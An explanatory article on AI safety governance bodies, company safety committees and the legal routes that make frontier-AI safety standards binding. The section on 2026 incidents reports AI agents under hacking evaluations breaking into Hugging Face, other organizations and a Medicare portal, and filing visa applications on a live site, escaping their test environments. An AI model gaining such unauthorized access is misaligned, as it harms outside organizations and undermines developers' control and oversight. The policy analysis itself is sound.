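# AI safety governance bodies, and whether industry-government boards can set binding standards

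## The kinds of AI safety body and what they do

AI safety governance bodies are organizations that write safety standards for the most capable AI models, or check that the companies training those models meet them. A standard here means a written requirement precise enough for an outsider to check whether a company meets it. A guideline is written advice that carries no consequences of its own for a company that ignores it. Some of these bodies are part of a single company, while others belong to industry, government, or both jointly, and several exist only on paper.

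These bodies work in a field with few laws. Tam's overview *United States* (November 2026) describes a federal government that favors voluntary safeguards, bills in Congress that have not passed, and a few states that have passed their own laws. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

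All of this concerns a small group of companies, the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Legislators have mostly defined them by the amount of computation used in training. Under SB 53, as National Law Review explains, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous year. Computation is a rough proxy for danger, and California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year. Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the bill would cover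 a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue tops $500 million or its yearly AI research budget tops $1 billion.

### The risks that the standards address

Most proposals address the same dangers. One is cyberattack, since a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can break into computer systems or help someone else do so. Another is that a model gives expert help to someone who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon. A third is loss of control, which mainly concerns agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. An agent is out of control when it does things its developer did not intend and the developer cannot reliably notice or stop it.

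SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft bill uses the same figures, and would let the government block a model only when harm on that scale is imminent and comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused widespread deaths or losses above $1 billion. A safety body's standards are of little use if it waits for a catastrophe before acting, so in practice most of its work concerns precautions and near misses, of which there were suddenly many in 2026.

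### Why the question became urgent in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. It did not yet know whose model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) reported that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability, and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and disclosed on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, in the earliest case in April. Google and Meta had also confirmed containment failures by the end of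 September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), and Australia's prime minister had revealed that an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer, in June. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) recounts a further disclosure by Anthropic in October, that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, none of which the department processed. The known damage was modest each time, but the episodes reflected poorly on self-checking. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, from OpenAI's own technical report, that the company had missed warning signs for weeks. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

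Calls for shared standards had begun before these disclosures and grew louder after them. Anthropic published its framework in June, and by the time Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight in July, the heads of all three leading laboratories had put a plan in writing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, able to block a model's release from its first day, while OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted a US-led international forum loosely modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*). On 12 September Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argued that each company should answer for its own products (ETV Bharat, *Google,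 OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). Ten days later the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry" (CNA, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*). All of them except Zuckerberg agreed that someone outside the individual company should check its work, but they disagreed about who should do it.

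### Four kinds of body

The simplest way to sort the candidates is by who controls them.

A company's own safety committee answers to the company that set it up. After the July break-in, for example, OpenAI wrote that it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on the stricter controls it had placed on its research systems, and that it would take the completed review to the committee and to a separate internal advisory group. Such a committee can learn of a problem long before outsiders do, but it depends on the company for its information and mandate, and its decisions apply only to that company.

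An industry-only body belongs to several companies, which agree on common rules and pay for the work themselves. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, to work on frontier safety and industry standards, among other aims (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan a more active one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would operate without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body can move quickly because nobody has to pass a law first, but it has no power over a company that declines to join unless customers, insurers or courts start to care about membership.

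In a joint body, industry and government share the work of writing, approving or enforcing standards. The leading example for AI is Hassabis's July proposal, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates US brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency. Joint bodies are attractive partly because industry can help fund them. Testing frontier models takes expensive computing and people whom the laboratories also want to hire, and Hassabis argued that the money would have to come mostly from industry. The worry is that firms will also shape the overseer they pay for.

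A public regulator is a government agency with legal power over companies whether or not they agree to it. On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Companies that fail to comply would face "significant penalties", and the existing Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical help. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement came without draft legislation, a starting date or a threshold for which companies the rules would cover.

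A government body is not necessarily a regulator. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It assesses frontier models, but its work grew out of an arrangement that companies entered voluntarily. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that it had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. An industry body with better funding could easily end up knowing more about frontier models than the government does.

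A plan can also move from one kind of body to another without much change in its design. The three companies behind SAFA first wanted federal oversight, which would have made it a joint body. That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

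### Six tasks

Knowing what kind of body an organization is therefore reveals little about its power. It is more useful to ask who does each of six governing tasks: writing the standard, approving it, monitoring compliance, judging whether a company has broken it, punishing breaches, and hearing appeals. The same organization seldom does all six.

The summer's incidents suggest a rule that before a developer tests a model's hacking ability, it must show that the test environment has no route to the outside world. Someone has to write this rule in terms an outsider can check, specifying whether the developer must show this once or before every run, and to whom. People inside the laboratories are well placed to draft such rules because they know what went wrong. Anthropic's list of measures that could have prevented its own incidents or made them less likely is close to a first draft. It includes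 checking every path to the internet before a test starts and monitoring the logs while it runs.

Approval is the power to reject a draft or send it back. When the body that writes a rule also approves it, no one else can block a weak rule. SB 53 takes the unusual approach of having each large developer write and publish its own safety framework, which the state does not approve but can enforce. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. This lets the state enforce a rule without knowing how to write one, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

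Monitoring compliance depends mostly on access. OpenAI brought in two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face incident, and they produced a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the analysis covered only the events of 7 to 13 July, the dates OpenAI had asked them to examine. Overseers have a more limited role when the company decides what they see than when they choose their own questions. Amodei's September commitment to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access is an attempt to reduce that limitation. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

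Judging whether a rule was breached is more than a formality when the facts are in dispute. Anthropic regards its three incidents as closer to an operational failure (a fault in how people had set up the tests) than to an alignment failure (a fault in the model's disposition to act as its developers intend). That may well be right. The distinction would make no difference under the sealed-environment rule above, because the environment was not sealed. Under a rule about how models must behave, it could determine whether there was a breach, so it would matter a good deal whether the company or someone else made that judgment.

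Penalties range from bad publicity to fines to a ban on releasing the model. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for any company above California's $500 million revenue threshold, so a single violation costs the largest developers very little. Halting a model would cost far more, so Anthropic's draft bill would let only the Commerce Department seek a halt, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington.

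The June dispute over two Anthropic models shows why appeals belong on the list. The US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a reported bypass of the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* observes that the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the order and how anyone could review it. A company that expects a safety body to pull its product overnight, with no way to appeal, has good reason to oppose creating that body.

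Existing arrangements tend to specify early tasks, such as testing, but not later ones, such as enforcement. SAFA's planners have described work on testing, incident reporting and certifying auditors, but Stan found no account of its enforcement powers. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor and have a committee of its own board review compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the end of the year as the deadline for hiring the auditor. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that fails the review faces no penalty under it.

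## What makes a safety standard binding

A standard is binding when someone other than the company can impose a consequence for breaking it, such as a fine, a damages award, a cancelled contract or the loss of a market. The wording matters little, because even "must" has no force if nobody can act on a breach. An insurer can make a mere recommendation very expensive to ignore by making it a condition of cover.

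A standard can be binding even if nobody enforces it or companies don't follow it, as events in 2026 showed, though people often use "binding" as if it covered enforcement and compliance too.

The European Union's AI Act is binding. The European Commission can investigate breaches and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the summer's break-ins. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which cites Bloomberg, reports that by December the Commission had sent only those requests but might open formal investigations that month or in January. The Act has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk. Neither company had yet been fined, and it was unclear whether they had complied with the Act.

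Companies also follow standards that nobody can enforce. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for stricter rules and pointed to their recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short on safety. The companies could end these voluntary pauses at any time.

The June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 imposed a heavy consequence without a published standard. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government disclosed neither the order nor its reasons. The most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a license for activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction.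 Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China, but never one this broad. Anthropic said the flaws at issue were minor and common to other models. Whether or not that was right, Anthropic had no written requirement it could have met beforehand.

### The 30-day test

The rule "submit each new frontier model for testing 30 days before release" can be used to compare the ways a privately written standard becomes binding. A voluntary version already exists. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told federal agencies to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The 30-day limit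 was a compromise. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Law firms still took the order seriously. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" but also describes it as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release timetables should allow for the 30 days. But the order gives agencies no power to act against a developer that refuses. It states that the section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, and that the order creates no right anyone can enforce in court.

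The rule also needs more detail before an outsider could check it. Someone has to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one, who does the testing and what access the testers get. "Release" is also ambiguous, since the executive order's 30-day period ends when a developer shares the model with other trusted partners, which may be well before the public sees it. Even if a group of industry experts settles all this and publishes the result, it is still a private document, and what happens to a company that ignores it depends on which of the following routes someone has taken.

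### Statutes and compulsory membership

The most direct way to make a safety standard binding is for a legislature to write it into a statute, or for an agency with the necessary authority to adopt it as a regulation. The law can refer to a private standard by title and date instead of copying out the text, which gives the standard legal force (lawyers call this incorporation by reference). The standard would then apply to a company whether or not the company had agreed to it. If the company released a model earlier than the standard allowed, the responsible agency could fine it or ask a court to stop the release, depending on the powers the legislature had granted.

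In the United States, the states have gone furthest in making safety standards binding, and ML Strategies considers Illinois's audit requirement stricter than the disclosure laws of California and New York. California's law, SB 53, could still make the 30-day rule binding indirectly. If a large developer included the rule in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, the state could seek a penalty for skipping the test.

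When a law adopts a safety standard, it normally adopts one edition. If that edition sets a 30-day period and the experts who wrote it later conclude that 30 days is too short, the legal requirement stays at 30 until the legislature or agency acts again. Letting the experts change the requirement themselves would be quicker, but private parties would then be making law, which raises a constitutional problem in the United States.

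A legislature can also require companies to join a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for the firms that fund it. For example, US brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA. An AI body with the same standing could fine, suspend or expel a member that released a model before the rules allowed. Expulsion is a serious threat only because the law keeps non-members out of the business. Without that law, a company could resign to avoid a large fine.

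### Contracts

Companies can bind themselves by contract, without legislation. The 30-day rule could appear in an industry body's membership agreement, a cloud provider's terms or a bank's contract for an AI service. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that the promises in the White House Accord may spread as customers write them into the terms they set for suppliers. A small developer that took no part in the Accord could then have the same obligations.

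Only the other party to a contract can enforce it, however. If a developer promised a bank 30 days of testing but delivered the model after ten, the bank could cancel or sue for its losses. But a bank that the model has not harmed has few losses to claim, and one that wanted the model quickly might be happy to waive the testing. The people whom the model might injure are not parties and generally cannot sue on the contract. This seems a serious weakness for rules about catastrophic risk, because most potential victims would be outside the contract.

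### Presumptions and safe harbors

A law may impose a general duty, such as managing serious risks, and state that a company following a named standard is presumed to have met it. EU product law relies heavily on such presumptions. A safe harbor is stronger because it protects a company that followed the standard from liability or penalties.

A company that refuses the 30-day test under such a law breaks no rule, but it gives up the easy way to prove that it met the general duty. It must then convince the regulator by other means, perhaps with longer testing of its own. If it cannot, the regulator can punish it for breaching the duty. Without that duty, the presumption has no force. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asks a related question about the Accord, which is whether a good audit means that the government will leave a company alone. The Accord does not address this, so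 its signers have promised audits without getting a safe harbor in return.

### Purchasing, insurance and market access

Some parties can enforce a safety test because they control something a developer wants. A government agency can make the test a condition of its purchases, and reject a developer that refuses or end its contract, though the developer can choose to do without government customers. An insurer can decline to cover an untested model, charge more for it, or refuse a claim if the policy required the test. Insurers care mainly about losses they would have to pay for, so insurance probably works better for ordinary business damage than for harms that policies exclude.

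Control over market access is much stronger, as the June shutdown of Anthropic's two models showed. Commerce could in principle require a license before any foreign national used a model that had not been tested. Trump's order of 2 June created no preclearance power, but it left agencies' existing legal powers intact, and Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic ten days later.

The Commerce Department ended the export controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, attributed the decision to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. DW reported that Anthropic was to cooperate with the government on a protocol and that OpenAI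 had also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A company that has just seen the government shut down a competitor's products will feel little freedom to refuse such a request.

Restricting market access is the quickest way to force a developer to accept the 30-day test, but a poor way to run the test routinely. Commerce probably used a power that concerns weapons of mass destruction, which would be hard to justify applying to every new model. When the terms are in a private letter, outsiders also cannot tell whether a company has met them or whether its competitors face the same ones.

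### Broken promises and the FTC

Courts can give a standard force even when no law mentions it. One way is through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Under the agency's test, restated in the Federal Register (2016), a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do or decide about a product. The FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception lists "failure to perform promised services" among the practices the agency has found misleading.

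If a developer advertises that outside testers examine every model for 30 days before release, and then releases one after ten days, the FTC can demand documents and testimony. It can also sue in federal court for an injunction without proving that any consumer was actually injured (Fair, 2019). More often, the company would settle and accept an order, and it would usually face civil penalties only if it later broke that order.

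The FTC would be enforcing honesty about testing. The developer could comply by testing for 30 days or by announcing that it had stopped doing so. A company that never made the promise would not be liable under this theory. The deception theory therefore gives companies the same reason as SB 53 does to promise less.

State attorneys general can use the same kind of argument under state law. On 14 October eight of them sued OpenAI, each in its own state court, alleging that it advertised ChatGPT as safe although the design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true, and OpenAI has pointed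 to the protections it has added for younger users. If the states win, a developer that broke a public promise about testing could face enforcement by many states, some of them less friendly to the industry than the federal government is.

### Negligence and industry custom

The other judicial route is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care that results in harm to someone else. To decide what was reasonable, courts look at what others in the same trade do. If nearly all frontier developers submitted their models 30 days before release, a person harmed by an untested model could use its developer's departure from that custom as evidence of carelessness, even if the developer had never signed anything. Arnold & Porter warns companies outside the Accord of this risk.

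The leading case on custom is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals court decision reproduced in Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*. In March 1928 two tugs, the Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The decision depended on a forecast that the weather bureau at Arlington broadcast the evening before the storm, but neither tug had a working radio to receive it. Four other tows had already taken shelter, partly because of a milder forecast that morning. The master of the Montrose testified that he would have done the same if he had received a report like the evening one.

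Only one tug company supplied radios, and the rest relied on sets that belonged to their crews, Judge Learned Hand wrote in a passage that Whitney excerpts for an economics course. Hand held the tugs unseaworthy anyway. He reasoned that common practice is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide what care requires.

*The T.J. Hooper* was a shipping case, but later courts have applied its reasoning to negligence generally. Syfert collects some of these decisions. In 2002, a federal appeals court treated industry custom as only some evidence of what is reasonable, because an entire industry may be negligent. In 2013, another wrote that even formal industry standards do not settle what is reasonable. If following custom were a complete defense, the companies in an industry could reduce their own legal duties by agreeing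 on a weak standard.

Following the 30-day rule would help a developer defend itself in court, but it wouldn't make the developer immune from suit. A victim could still argue that such a capable model needed 90 days, or that the company ignored what the testers found. A court could also hold a developer negligent for skipping advance testing even if no other developer did any. Cato suggests that the Accord might become "de facto law as a legal custom", but under the cases, custom is only evidence of reasonable care, however widespread it is.

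The larger limitation is that nobody can bring a negligence claim until someone has been hurt. The victim must prove that the missing test would have prevented the harm. In the tug case, the master of the Montrose supplied that proof himself. For an AI model, the victim would need to show that 30 days of testing would have exposed the flaw and that the company would have acted on it. The company would hold most of the evidence. A victim who won would normally get money, not an order that the developer submit its next model for testing.

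### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A moral obligation does not make a standard binding under the definition used here. A company that broke its word might get bad publicity, but critics can create that without a standard, and if bad publicity were enough, every rule would be binding. According to National Law Review, the document creates no legal duty and has no agency to supervise compliance.

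Cato replies that the promises are public, so the FTC might be able to punish a company that fails to keep them. The wording quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* gives this argument some support. The signers called the controls and audits critical "regardless of whether this is required of companies" and said that each company was committed to them. They also said that the measures would give customers confidence in the technology. A signer that never hired an auditor would have some difficulty explaining these statements. Arnold & Porter adds that the Securities and Exchange Commission could act against a public company whose departure from its commitment amounted to a material misrepresentation.

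This argument probably holds for a signer that does nothing, but it is much weaker for one that does the minimum. The companies promised "robust" controls, and Cato itself asks who would decide whether they are robust. The Accord doesn't set auditor qualifications or testing methods, or require anyone to publish the results. A company could hire a lenient auditor for a narrow review, keep the report private and still reasonably claim to have kept its word.

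The FTC would also have to show that the broken promise mattered to consumers. A business buying an AI system may well care about outside audits, but it is less clear that a person choosing a chatbot cares about a board committee. A company might also argue that a declaration signed at the White House is political speech, not the kind of commercial claim the FTC polices.

The theory also applies only to those who promised something. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign the accord. Cato's main worry is a future laboratory that has not signed and sees no reason to comply.

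It is also unclear whether the FTC wants the job. ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* reports that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing and had said earlier in September that there were already plenty of laws for AI. He also co-chairs a White House task force on AI. Still, Holland & Knight (2026) describes the administration's policy as limiting enforcement theories that might slow AI while preserving the FTC's power over misleading commercial claims, which is the power Cato's argument relies on.

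The agency has begun investigating two of the signers, Anthropic and OpenAI. On 14 October it sent them demands of more than 50 pages each, covering safety incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, but by early November it had announced no action against either company. The investigation began before the Accord, so it does not test Cato's theory, although an agency considering a deception case would be expected to request marketing materials.

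The 30-day rule is not in the Accord, so a signer that skips the test does not break a promise under it. If the signers added the rule, the FTC would have a much simpler case than it has with "robust" controls, because it would only need to compare two dates.

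## Safety boards and committees inside AI companies

The people best placed to stop an unsafe model work for the company that built it, and most frontier developers have given that job to a committee, council or officer. Such a body's ability to resist management depends on who can appoint and dismiss its members and who can change its rules. It is only an adviser if the chief executive can do all of this, but its decisions can come close to binding the company if someone outside management holds one of these powers.

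### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls the business. Its board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

The committee's present powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had opposed the plan, called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable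 mission in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reproduces some of the Delaware terms. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, not to the corporation it oversees. It can order the corporation to reduce a risk and can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may not consider profit, only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

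OpenAI's nonprofit board appoints the committee and alone appoints the corporation's directors. OpenAI must also warn Delaware before significantly changing its governance, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California set its terms in a signed agreement with the company, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to, and her office planned to monitor the company every quarter. The committee's powers are therefore binding on OpenAI in a way that an ordinary board committee's are not. However, the states are protecting the committee's right to decide, and it would probably break none of the terms if it approved a dangerous model in good faith.

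Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more information had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging, but noted that nobody outside the company knows when or why the committee asked. However, it also found that everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter sat on the corporation's board, so the nonprofit's directors were largely overseeing themselves. OpenAI had promised that a second director would serve only the nonprofit by late October 2026, but had not yet named one in September. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members had any staff of their own.

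A safety committee can act only on problems it hears about, so it depends on staff to report them. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to the hacking evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the company's safety committee.

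OpenAI has published two sets of safety rules. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, commits it to stop developing a model further once the model reaches a "critical" level of dangerous capability, and covers models that only its own staff use. In May 2026 it published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, the newer document leaves out the commitment to stop and mostly covers models released to outsiders. But it is the one that exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53, so the stricter promise is harder for California to enforce. The Preparedness Framework was also unfinished when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra critical for hacking ability. OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for critical models before it built one, but had not done so. In August it said that it would update the framework.

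OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, which could disrupt these arrangements. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the nonprofit's special shares and the committee's contractual rights will remain in place after the listing.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has no nonprofit parent. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors put the public first but does not make them answerable to it. The trust is meant to fill that gap. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, the trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors.

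The trust cannot halt a model itself or, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, dismiss the chief executive. It has to choose directors who would do these things. Trust-appointed directors became a majority only in April 2026, according to a company announcement quoted by Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics. One of them resigned in May. The forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that the seat was still empty in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust therefore went about five months without a majority because it had not filled the vacancy.

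Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the offering to put growing pressure on the company's unusual structure, but its designers had prepared for pressure from investors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and public shareholders cannot outvote either the trust or the co-founders' company, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

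The founders are the more likely source of a challenge. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. Employees hold their own class of shares, which vote only on a few special matters. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row. After the transition, the founders' share and the employees' special shares disappear. The trust would then have the most influence in the company. Thezvi doubts that it is ready for the role, because it looks to him like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

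The listing did give ordinary shareholders a new power to sue over Anthropic's public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to make directors weigh a public benefit corporation's public purpose, and those who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At the offer price, 2 percent of Anthropic was worth about $22 billion, so the lower threshold made it possible for a single pension fund to sue. Such a suit would be hard to win, because courts defer to directors who are well informed and have no personal interest in the decision. Someone harmed by a model could not bring one without owning shares.

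Management makes the decisions about particular models. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and informed the board and the trust. Jared Kaplan, who became the officer that year, is a senior scientist who knows the models well, but as one of the seven co-founders he is not an outsider. The board has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

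### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have nothing comparable to the trust or to OpenAI's agreements with the two states. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews its research and products, and an AGI Safety Council, led by its co-founder Shane Legg, which deals with extreme risks from very capable systems. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and lists the councils among the bodies that may review whether those safeguards are adequate. Both councils are made up of Google's own staff, and Google can change their membership or mandate. In 2019, Google dissolved an external council on AI ethics nine days after appointing its eight members, following employee protests against one of them.

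Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, commits the company to stop developing a model that poses a critical risk the company cannot reduce. Senior managers decide whether a model poses such a risk. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholder votes, can replace the directors those managers answer to.

xAI's August 2025 Risk Management Framework provides for individual "risk owners", employees responsible for particular dangers, but not for an independent committee with power over releases. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, but Musk kept control of the combined company. In practice, at both Meta and xAI, the person who can stop a release also stands to gain the most from it.

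### A board shared by OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up an early joint body, the Deployment Safety Board, to approve either company's release of models above a certain level of capability. Since each company could put the other's models into its own products, a shared board would in theory stop one from releasing a model the other thought unsafe.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft at first denied this, but later confirmed that the tests had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand, though it approved them afterwards.

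Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes a second problem. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one. The directors then learned of the Indian test by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor.

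The two companies had imposed the requirement for the board's approval on themselves, and each was free to overlook the other's breach. Microsoft had a product to launch, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computers. A joint committee of two business partners can have all the necessary technical knowledge but no member with a reason to object.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

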